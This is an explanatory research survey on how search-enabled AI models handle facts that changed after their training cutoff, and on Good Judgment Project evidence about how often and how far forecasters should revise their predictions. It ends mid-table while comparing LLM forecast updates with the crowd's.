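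The weights contained nothing about the capture because of the cutoff, but a search that morning could still have supplied the news. The Tow Center's diagnosis is therefore more useful for fixing the problem, and Perplexity's explanation supports that diagnosis. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system spent less computing power on the answer and may have relied on old data.

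However, the correct answer on 5 January is weak evidence that ChatGPT searches inconsistently. Marcus found the problem gone a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. By 5 January, a search could also find many more reports. Someone could have distinguished these explanations by asking ChatGPT the same question dozens of times on the first morning and recording whether it searched each time.

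Even without a search, ChatGPT had no grounds for flatly denying an event dated after its cutoff.

### Changes that the question does not mention

Models search more often when a question contains a cue about time, such as a year or the word "recent". *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) uses 200 questions written from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with such a cue and 82% of those without one. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, respectively.

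Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of those without. When it searched, it was right on 38 of 39 questions. On 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search, it answered that it lacked enough information, so a model can indicate that it does not know something and still fail to look it up. The prompt told Mistral and Grok to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction. Comparing each model's search rates with and without a cue is therefore more informative than ranking the models against each other.

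Many requests don't mention the outdated fact. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, and it included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked about the museum directly, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

The researchers tested this contrast on eight models, using people who had recently died or left office. One direct question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The matching request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. They kept a request only if the model recommended the person every time with search off. If the model stopped recommending the person once search was on, it had most likely picked up the death or departure from the search results.

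| Change | Median drop in accuracy from direct question to request, low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Person has died | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Person has left office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, models answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all configurations, so the news was easy to find. In 13 of the 15 configurations examined in detail, more than 75% of failures on deaths occurred because the model never searched to check whether the person was still alive. Models checked more often whether someone still held an office, probably because officeholders change routinely.

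These drops are larger than an ordinary user would see, because the selection kept only the requests with the strongest stale beliefs. They still show that a system can search on nearly every question and miss the change by looking up something else.

### Do newer models search more readily?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models search more often. In Kale's test, the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched most often. But GPT-5 searched more often than GPT-5 mini, which has the same release date, so size may matter as much as age. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were the most likely to search when searching could not help.

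Phukan and colleagues found that effort can greatly affect how often a model searches. GPT-5.4 searched on 41.5% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 97.5% at high effort, where it was more accurate than any other model. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 searched on only 77%, compared with more than 92% for the others. When it searched as often as they did, it was nearly as accurate.

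Total use of search is rising. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that page requests triggered by questions to AI assistants rose more than 15-fold on its network over 2025. Part of that growth comes from more people asking questions. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Searching more often would be cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic charge about one cent per search, according to Kale. In the earlier example of an office held for four years on average, 31% of the names are wrong when the model's knowledge is 18 months old. If search corrects 70% of those errors, it prevents an error in about 22% of cases, at a cost of roughly 5 cents per error avoided. This estimate leaves out the extra waiting time and the cost of processing the pages.

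Searching every time has a drawback. The over-searching study found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining those that don't. A search for something unknowable still returns pages, and the model may base an answer on them.

### Queries tied to an old year

A model that assumes it is still in an earlier year may put that year in its web searches. In May 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its searches, as in "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024". Telling it the date seemed to help, according to the forum thread *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025). Another user reported in *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* that a later model, Composer 1.5, also put "2024" in a query about monitoring software.

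An outdated date filter does more damage than an outdated year in the search keywords. The keyword favors older pages but still lets newer ones appear, while a filter that ends in 2024 removes everything published since, and the results don't show that anything is missing. In chat-ui, Hugging Face's open-source chat program, models filled in search filters with old dates from their training data. chat-ui's *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* attributes this partly to the program's own instructions, which told the model to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". Models took this as a ban on the current year. The developers reworded the instruction and added today's date in a format that models could copy into the filter.

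These are individual reports, and nobody seems to have counted how often queries contain an old year. For the three models with usable figures, Kale attributes 39% to 45% of failed searches on changed facts to poor queries, a category that also includes queries that left out a name or a condition.

### Queries built on a false premise

A query can also assume something untrue. Suzgun and colleagues took a set of English news questions, changed one detail in each, and gave 100 of them to each of four chatbots. For every question, the chatbots could answer that there was insufficient information. One question asked what percentage of the Project 2025 policies had been started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53% but attributed it to a different organization.

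| Model | Correct despite the false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same chatbots answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly. The researchers suggest that models treat the user's version of events as true and then look for information that fits. Grok 4 often recovered because its search found the right facts even when it had not detected the error.

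The false details were invented rather than outdated, but a stale name could have a similar effect. If a model searches for what a former finance minister said about the budget, it will mostly find articles from that minister's time in office, which seem to confirm that the person still holds the post. Searching for the name of the current finance minister avoids this problem. The test covered only four days of English news, and the researchers designed the questions to mislead, so ordinary users would see fewer such errors.

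### Pages that are themselves out of date

The web contains the same surplus of old text as the training data. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for the effect of outdated information, retrieval systems returned outdated passages more than half the time. When the ranking ignored time, they returned outdated passages slightly more often than current ones. If a question asks who holds a minister's post, an article about the former minister matches its words just as well as one about the new minister.

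Commercial search services seem to take dates into account. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined 97,968 records of AI search results. For time-sensitive queries, 61% of the cited pages with a known date were less than 30 days old, compared with 32% overall. But a recent date does not guarantee that a page's facts are current, since an article from yesterday can repeat last year's figure. An old page can also still be correct, for example if it describes a ten-year-old law that remains in force.

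Poor sources cause a larger share of failed searches when the fact has changed. In Kale's analysis, for the three models with usable figures, they caused 40% to 48% of the failed searches on changed facts, compared with 23% to 34% of those on fixed historical facts.

An AI service can also go to the right address and get an old version of the page. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services about test pages on their own web servers, each marked with a unique code. The codes and server logs showed whether a service had fetched the page again or used a stored copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused copies fetched for other users and largely ignored websites' instructions on how long a copy stays valid. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes to a day or more.

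A day's delay hardly matters if a minister was replaced six months ago, but it does on a morning like that of 3 January. None of the services read content that appears only after a page runs its JavaScript, such as many live prices and counters. xAI also read only the first half megabyte of a page, so it would miss new entries added at the bottom of a very long log.

In the BBC news test, finding the right page was the main obstacle. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 38.8% of the errors to a failure to find relevant material, and another 32.7% to the use of a related source with different details. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. For one Hindi question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, models correctly used the English pages they found, which gave 10–12%, but the question was based on the BBC's Hindi report, which gave 7%.

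Search can also return pages that are too new. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about laws that had since been amended. Models with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones, which would make sense if search engines favor the current version of a statute. Someone who needs to know what the law was when they signed a contract could get the wrong rule. The paper recommends an archive of dated versions for such questions.

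### When the page contradicts the weights

Searching corrects a stale belief only if the model follows the current page it finds, and earlier studies disagree widely on how often models do. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these studies. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent text that argued against the remembered answer, and the models followed the text 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one swapped name may read oddly, while a real news report about a new minister gives a consistent account.

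Facts that change over time may be the hardest to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments that gave models text contradicting what they had learned. How changeable a fact was predicted resistance to the text more consistently than any other factor examined, including how well known the fact was. This may be because the training data contains several answers to questions about such facts, which leaves the model with competing memories.

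Small models also tend to rely on memory. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) examined 66 questions that a search agent with 1.7 billion weights got wrong and a larger model got right. In 33 of them, the small model had relied on false memories or distrusted what it retrieved. In one example, the untrained version wrote that it needed to search for the director of *The Great Silence*, but then answered from memory and named Sergio Leone instead of the actual director, Sergio Corbucci.

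Large commercial systems rarely reject what they find. In the BBC test, 8.2% of the errors, or about 1% of all answers, came from a model overriding the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 21% of its errors, which fits the reports of that model treating true news as fiction. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless 93.7%.

### When the page is wrong and the weights are right

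A model that follows every page it finds will also follow outdated and false ones. ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was among the earlier studies to show that incorrect text can override a model's correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the same problem with information that had once been true. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. For example, routine beta-blockers used to be standard advice after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally.

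Researchers first asked models each question without a document, then added an outdated one and counted how many correct answers became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Current documents persuaded models in 97% to 100% of trials. Outdated documents also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a more capable model.

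These figures make it possible to estimate when search does more good than harm. Let m be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without search, r the chance that the page it finds is current, f the chance that it follows a current page, and g the chance that an outdated page overturns a correct answer. Accuracy with search is then

r·f + (1 − r)·m·(1 − g),

and this is higher than m if

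r > m·g / (f − m·(1 − g)).

With f = 0.98 and the Qwen model's g = 0.37, search helps a model that already knows half of the answers as long as more than 28% of the pages are current. If the model knows 90% of the answers, more than 81% of the pages must be current. Instructing the model to follow the document raises that threshold to 89%.

For facts that changed after the cutoff, m is close to zero, so an outdated page can do little further harm. The risk is greatest for facts that changed before the cutoff and that the model has learned well. The formula assumes a single page, as in the experiment. A real search returns several, and a current page may show that another is outdated. But old pages often outnumber new ones, and *Task Matters* (2025) summarizes research finding that models tend to favor the answer that more documents support.

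Kale measured how often live search corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones, using questions about fixed historical facts. GPT-5 mini corrected 246 of the 363 answers it had got wrong without search, but spoiled 26 of the 244 it had got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 295 of 438 and spoiled 33 of 243. Both models corrected far more answers than they spoiled, partly because they had so many wrong answers to correct.

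### Would a date on the page be enough?

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether putting a date on each document keeps models from following outdated advice. For each of 50 reversals in advice, they gave models the same old document with two versions of the question, one dated while the advice still applied and one dated after it had been replaced. Changing the question's date made only a small difference to how often models followed the document.

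If the prompt also specified when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less. A model can see from a publication date how old a page is, but it still has to work out whether something has replaced the page.

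The researchers then copied the model's internal numbers for the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other, much as Hossain and colleagues had done with dated and plain questions. The answer shifted strongly towards the one that fitted the copied date, while copying the numbers for the document's date had almost no effect. So the large models can use the question's date to determine whether a document applies. The experiment does not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected cases in which the model already responded to the date.

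Search systems can also rank results by how recent they are and whether anything has replaced them. Doing so reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but many web pages have no date or a misleading one.

### Carrying the new fact through the answer

A model can find the right fact and still not use it. For the three models with usable figures in Kale's test, between 11% and 16% of the failed searches on changed facts had returned the right information, but the answer did not reflect it. In the false-premise test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected the false premise in 78 of 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it detected the premise and still answered wrongly in at least 32. Sometimes it failed to find the correct information, and sometimes it chose a wrong option despite having pointed out the error.

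New information can also affect only part of an answer. For example, small OLMo 2 models stated the correct year but used verb tenses that fit an earlier one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens after a search. Doing so would require checking every statement that depends on the changed fact, but most tests score only a single name or number.

A long answer also depends on many facts, and one search may update only one of them. Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 for a briefing that names ten officials, whose posts each change hands every four years on average. If the model's knowledge is five months old, each name has a 90% chance of being current, and the chance that all ten are current is about 35%. Looking up one name raises that chance only to 39%. If an election replaced several of the officials at once, the errors would cluster, and a fully correct list would be somewhat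 more likely. To be confident in the whole list, the model has to check all ten names, including those the user never mentioned.

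## What do human forecasters gain from frequent small updates?

A probability can go out of date because time has passed, even when every fact behind it is still true. The best evidence on how people keep forecasts current comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events between 2011 and 2015, and won a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

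The volunteers who revised often and in small steps were the most accurate. Frequent revision seems to help by keeping a forecast current, while small steps are mostly a sign that the first forecast was already good.

### A forecast stands until its author revises it

The tournament ran for four seasons of nine or ten months, with more than 100 questions in each. One question was whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Participants gave a probability and could revise it until the question closed.

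Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the project gave it a Brier score every day. These scores ranged from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question the score was twice the squared error. The project then averaged each person's daily scores over all the days the question was open, using the other participants' average score for days before the person's first forecast.

Averaging Brier scores over every day a question was open penalized late updates. Suppose a question is open for 90 days and a forecaster starts at 50%. News on day 30 justifies 90%, and the forecaster turns out to be right. Revising immediately gives a score of 0.5 for 30 days and 0.02 for 60 days, an average of 0.18, where lower is better. Waiting until day 60 gives an average of 0.34, and never revising gives 0.50.

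Even so, most people hardly revised their forecasts. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) examined 166 questions from the first two years. Participants gave an average of 1.8 forecasts per question and a median of one, although half the questions stayed open for 72 days or more. Volunteers received a gift certificate for taking part, but no money for accuracy or updating. The most accurate forecasters appeared on a leaderboard, and the top 2% each season became "superforecasters", who worked in teams the following season.

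### Separating frequency, size and confirmation

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The study covers 481 questions from all four seasons and measures three habits separately:

- **Frequency** is the number of forecasts per question, including the first but not counting repeats of the same number.
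- **Size** is the average distance between one forecast and the next, again ignoring repeats.
- **Confirmation** is the share of forecasts in which someone actively re-entered the number they had already given.

For example, a forecaster who enters 25%, re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9% has a frequency of 3. The average update size is 28 percentage points, and one forecast in four is a confirmation.

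A habit and a score measured on the same questions could be related by accident, for instance if a few surprising events led to both large revisions and bad scores. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The habits were very stable, with a correlation between halves of 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

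Dividing the forecasters at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median size (19 points) gives four groups:

| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

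On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.292 by putting 62% on the right answer every day, and 0.432 by putting 54% on it.

The last two columns show where the difference comes from. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, for example when events given 80% happen only 70% of the time. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a constant for the difficulty of the questions. Discrimination accounts for about 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups, so the small, frequent updaters did better mainly because they were better at telling which events would happen, and only slightly because their probabilities were better calibrated.

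Confirmation, or re-entering the same number, mattered less than the frequency and size of updates. Lower scores are better. In a model with all three habits, going from one standard deviation below the average to one above it changed the expected score from 0.39 to 0.33 for frequency, from 0.33 to 0.39 for size, and from 0.35 to 0.37 for confirmation. People who confirmed their forecasts more often were slightly less accurate, despite the effort.

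### Good first forecasts and good last forecasts

The frequency and size of updates correlate with accuracy at different times. Atanasov and colleagues found no relationship between how often people updated and how accurate their first forecasts were, but frequency was the best predictor of how accurate their last forecasts were. People who updated one standard deviation more often had final scores 0.18 standard deviations better.

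Much of this gain probably comes from timing. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, note that forecasts should improve as an event approaches and information accumulates. In the tournament, forecasts entered just before a question closed scored about 0.73 standard deviations better than those entered when it opened. Once timing was accounted for, each further forecast by the same person improved the score by only about 0.01. So people who update often benefit mostly because their latest forecast is recent on any given day.

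Small updates, by contrast, were mainly a sign of a good first forecast. Forecasters who made them started out much more accurate, but their advantage shrank over time, and in the last third of the period a question was open, update size no longer predicted accuracy. If the evidence eventually points to 10%, someone who began at 20% has to move only ten points, while someone who began at 60% has to move fifty. The researchers conclude that good forecasters could tell that their earlier estimates needed little correction.

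Forecasters who update often also differ somewhat from those who make small updates. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small updaters to the hare. The frequent updaters logged in more often, read more news, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. The small updaters did well on tests of logical and mathematical reasoning but weren't especially hardworking or well informed. The most accurate forecasters combined both sets of qualities.

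### Do people react too little or too much?

Psychologists have found evidence that people both underreact and overreact to new information. In 1968, Ward Edwards described people as conservative, meaning that they move their estimates in the direction the evidence points, but not far enough. Later research showed that people also give too much weight to recent or memorable information and too little to how often similar events have happened, which would lead them to overreact.

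If overreaction were the main problem in the tournament, the forecasters would have done better with smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating every forecaster's history with each step up to 30% smaller or larger. With steps 30% smaller, a sequence of 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 39%, 14%. They then scored the last forecast in each altered sequence.

Shrinking everyone's updates made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores, but only by 0.3%. Of the individual forecasters, 65% would have gained from larger updates, 25% from smaller ones, and 10% from neither. Even people who made small updates would have done slightly better with larger ones. "Make small updates" is therefore bad advice for the typical forecaster in this group, although the people who made them were the most accurate.

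A different test seems to contradict this. The economists Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much a forecast should move if its author updates correctly. Add up the squares of all the changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. On average, the sum should equal

p₀(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the first forecast. Most people in the tournament exceeded this amount, which sounds like overreaction. The average excess was 0.074 for forecasters with large updates and only 0.006 for those with small ones.

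However, a forecaster can exceed the benchmark without reacting to anything. Suppose someone gives a probability p, never revises it, and the true chance is q. The only movement is the final jump, and its expected square exceeds the benchmark by

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = (p − q)(2p − 1).

With p at 90% and q at 70%, an overconfident first forecast produces an excess of 0.16. Such overconfidence may explain why infrequent updaters had a larger excess than frequent ones (0.044 against 0.024). Excess movement is therefore also compatible with the simulation, in which most people reacted slightly too little to later news.

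The same arithmetic shows why frequent updates tend to be small. If a forecast's total squared movement is V, spread evenly over n revisions, each step has a size of √(V/n), so four times as many revisions should make each step half as large. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and the main group made 2.0, or about four revisions against one. Their average steps were 11 points and 20 points respectively, which is close to what the formula predicts for two forecasters who differ only in how often they revise. But among the 515 ordinary forecasters, frequency explained less than 8% of the variation in step size, so most of that variation must have other causes, such as the quality of the first forecast.

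### What an hour of training changed

The forecasters chose how often to update, so it is hard to know whether the frequent updaters were more accurate because of the habit. The training experiment is stronger evidence because the project randomly assigned about half of the participants to a one-hour course. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average conflicting sources, and to revise when new information came in, but it did not tell them to make small updates.

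The training course improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% over a season. Trained participants made 2.2 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Their updates were also about 12% smaller, and the evidence for this difference is stronger (p = 0.012).

Atanasov and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in accuracy came through each habit. More frequent updating accounted for 17% of the gain (95% confidence interval: −2% to 35%), and smaller updates accounted for 29% (9% to 55%).

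These percentages are less certain than the effect of the course, because people were randomly assigned to the course but chose how far to move their forecasts. If starting from past frequencies gave people better first forecasts, their later updates would shrink, and some of the gain attributed to smaller updates would come from the better first forecasts. The sample also includes only people who revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, which the course may have encouraged. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to forecast better and that their updates become smaller when they do, but not that smaller updates alone would help.

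### Updating when nothing happens

Many forecasts need regular revision even if there is no news. Suppose the chance that a government will fall within a year is 30%, and that it is equally likely to fall at any time. The survival formula used earlier for office-holders also applies here. If the government is still in place after a fraction t of the year, the chance that it will fall in the time that remains is

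p(t) = 1 − 0.7^(1 − t).

After six uneventful months, this gives 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. The figure falls to 8.5% after nine months and 3% with one month left. A careful forecaster who revised monthly would make small updates, lowering the estimate by two or three points each time.

Leaving the forecast at 30% gets more expensive as the deadline approaches. The extra cost is again the squared error in the probability, doubled on the tournament's scale:

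| Time passed | Correct forecast | Expected score if updated | Expected score if left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | 16% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 9 months | 8.5% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 11 months | 3% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Neglecting a forecast worsens its score by about 0.05 on average over all the days such questions are open. For comparison, the gap between the best and worst groups of forecasters was 0.14. If the government does fall, the updated forecast scores worse than the neglected one: at six months, it would score 1.40 for that day, against 0.98. But this happens in only 16% of cases, and the updated forecast's better scores in the rest more than make up for it.

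Most questions in the tournament were like this. Of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, 92% depended on timing, and 73% both depended on timing and ended with no change. On that 73%, small updates strongly predicted accuracy. On the others, the link was only about a third as strong and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between update frequency and accuracy was nearly the same in both sets. The comparison is rough because only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the other questions, but it suggests that small updates may be a sign of accuracy mainly when events move slowly or not at all.

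Deadlines do not seem to explain why confirming an old forecast was associated with worse accuracy either. Re-entering 30% after six quiet months is a mistake on a question with a deadline, but the estimated loss of accuracy from confirming was, if anything, smaller on the deadline questions that ended without change. Forecasters who re-entered their old numbers may have been reluctant to change their minds.

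### Why a good forecast can drift in one direction

A fall in a forecast from 30% to 28%, 26% and 24% does not necessarily show that its author is updating too slowly. A correct forecast only has to equal the average of the forecasts that its author expects to hold later, so a likely small fall can be balanced by an unlikely large rise. The idea that a predictable step should have been taken already is roughly right for a share price, because traders who expect a rise will buy until it has happened.

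In the example, there is a 2.9% chance that the government will fall in the first month, and the forecast will then jump to 100%. Otherwise it will drop to 27.9%. The average is

0.029 × 100% + 0.971 × 27.9% ≈ 30%.

So the forecast will fall in 97 months out of 100, but the forecaster is right not to lower it in advance. A forecaster who dropped straight to 5% because the number "always goes down" would be badly overconfident, since the event still happens in 30% of cases.

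Drift can also occur without a deadline effect. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning an election, and that each new poll favors the eventual winner 70% of the time. The next poll will favor this candidate with a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

By Bayes' rule, a good poll raises the forecast to about 90%, and a bad one lowers it to about 63%. The average forecast after the poll is still 80%, but a rise is more likely than a fall. Evidence usually supports a well-founded forecast, and the less common contrary evidence moves it further.

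Drift alone therefore can't show whether someone updates too slowly. A better check is to compare many of their forecasts with what happened. If events given 16% after several revisions happen about 16% of the time, the forecaster is updating fast enough. A slow updater's first forecasts may be well calibrated, but the later ones stay too close to the starting point, so events given 80% happen, say, 90% of the time.

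Praising forecasters because the crowd later moves towards them is just as misleading. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 80% to each of ten events, and one forecaster gives 95% to all of them. Eight of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards that forecaster. Yet the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.365, worse than the crowd's 0.32.

### How far the tournament result extends

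The evidence that frequent updating helps partly reflects forecasters' effort. The number of times people logged in was by far the strongest predictor of how often they updated. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* calls update frequency, together with willingness to change one's mind, the biggest difference between top forecasters and the rest. The commenter adds that people who put in the time do better. Effort doesn't explain everything, because forecasters who made small updates did well without working harder than others. But nobody randomly assigned people to update more or less often, so the benefit of an extra update remains uncertain.

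That benefit probably shrinks as updates become more frequent. Among 175 superforecasters, the link between update frequency and overall accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main group and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between small steps and accuracy was as strong as in the main group. When people give only two forecasts per question, a revision usually adds valuable new information. Atanasov and colleagues warn that at much higher rates, further updates could stop helping or even do harm, because forecasters may start reacting to irrelevant news.

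Small updates are also unsuitable when information arrives in large pieces. A drug trial can settle a question that has been open for years, and a forecaster who moves only from 50% to 55% after a decisive result has updated far too little. In a 2009 study of companies' supply chains, experts' small adjustments to statistical forecasts made the forecasts worse, while larger adjustments improved them. However, the experts were correcting a model's output, not their own estimates, and may have made some of the small changes just to show that they were paying attention.

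The later evidence mostly agrees with the original result, but little of it is independent. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reanalyzed the same 515 forecasters. Larger updates correlated with worse scores on other questions at 0.45, and more frequent updates with better scores at 0.32. They also cite an analysis of different seasons of the same project, which found a correlation of 0.49 for frequency. They stress that these relationships are not causal, so the correlations are more useful for finding good forecasters than for training them.

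Alpha Theory, a company whose clients forecast share prices, describes another comparison on its blog, covering 108 questions and 167,000 forecasts. Superforecasters updated about four times as often as other people, in steps about half as large, and their error was 36% lower. This matches the pattern in the original data, including the square-root relationship between frequency and size. However, superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so the comparison cannot show that frequent small updates made them more accurate.

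*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* compares questions rather than forecasters. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the crowd was less accurate on questions where its forecast had moved more. Difficult questions probably cause both the movement and the errors, so this result is weak evidence about how any individual should update.

### Old entries in a crowd forecast

Neglected forecasts also affect crowd averages. Most people forecast once or twice and never return, so many of the forecasts in a crowd's average are weeks or months old. Suppose that in the government example, 30 people enter 30% at the start of the year, and ten new people enter 16% after six quiet months. The average of all 40 is 26.5%, even though all ten recent forecasts are 16%.

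Organizers can drop old entries or give them less weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein keep only the newest 72% of forecasts on a question. In this example, that lowers the average only to about 25%, because most of the remaining entries are still old. Halving an entry's weight for every month of its age would lower the average to about 17%. But on questions with little news and no deadline, old forecasts may still be good, and discounting them heavily leaves a smaller and noisier crowd.

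*Kairosis* (2024) proposes a method that estimates when the crowd's view last changed and discounts forecasts that probably came before that change. After an important announcement, the method can set aside nearly all older forecasts, while in a quiet period it can keep using them. It also discounts forecasts gradually by age, because using only those made since the latest change would assume that no significant information has emerged after it.

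Satopää and colleagues treat the crowd's belief as a hidden quantity that changes from day to day, with each forecast as a noisy measurement of it. They write the belief as log-odds, X = log(p/(1 − p)), and assume

Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where wₜ is the effect of the day's random shocks. A value of γ above 1 pushes the belief further from 50% each day. The researchers expected such values for their questions because all of them had to be settled within a set time. This builds a predictable drift into the model. It can still be consistent with correct updating, as the election example shows: after the next poll, the average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.59, while the average probability stays at 80%.

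Metaculus calculates the crowd's forecast as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Users can also reaffirm an old forecast or withdraw it. A withdrawn forecast stops gaining or losing points and no longer counts towards the median.

Discounting old forecasts seems to work well when combined with other corrections. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested several methods on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate was a crowd average that dropped the oldest 28% of forecasts and gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had updated often. It then moved the result away from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. Its AUROC was 0.985, higher than that of any statistical model Martin had expected to improve on it. The test did not measure how much of this accuracy came from dropping old forecasts.

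## Do language models revise their forecasts well when news arrives?

A human forecaster who returns to a question after a month remembers the old number and some of the reasons for it, and only has to decide what has changed. A language model starts again from the same frozen knowledge each time, unless the input includes its earlier forecast. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, using a separate request for each forecast and leaving out the model's earlier ones.

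One advantage of making each forecast from scratch is that an outdated forecast isn't left in place. A model that knows today's date and the deadline can account for months without news, whereas most volunteers in the forecasting tournament never revisited their first forecast.

The drawback is noise. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each question, with web search. On questions from forecasting sites, the standard deviation s between runs was 9.4 percentage points. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, two runs differ on average by

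2s/√π ≈ 11 points.

That is as large as a superforecaster's average revision. If a model gives 40% in March and 51% in April, the change may be noise rather than a response to April's news. Averaging several runs on each date reduces this noise.

Storing only the old forecast can also lead the model to count evidence twice, because it may find an article that already influenced that forecast. A useful record therefore has to include the reasons for the forecast.

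### Comparing a model's shift with the crowd's

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test built from 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. The model forecasts once as of the day the question opened and again as of the day of the news, with the news item in its prompt. The test compares the model's shift, Δp, with the crowd's shift over the same period, Δh.

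They use the crowd as the standard because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether an update was sensible. Raising a forecast from 60% to 65% after favorable news can be right even if the event doesn't happen.

They compare direction by labeling each shift as up, down or unchanged and counting how often the model's label matches the crowd's. They compare size by averaging the squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, (Δp − Δh)². A second measure of size divides each shift by the average of the probabilities before and after it, so a move from 2% to 4% counts as 67% and a move from 50% to 52% counts as 4%.

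| Model | Direction matches crowd | Squared error of shift | Growth in squared gap to crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 25% | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 35% | 0.023 | 0.021 |
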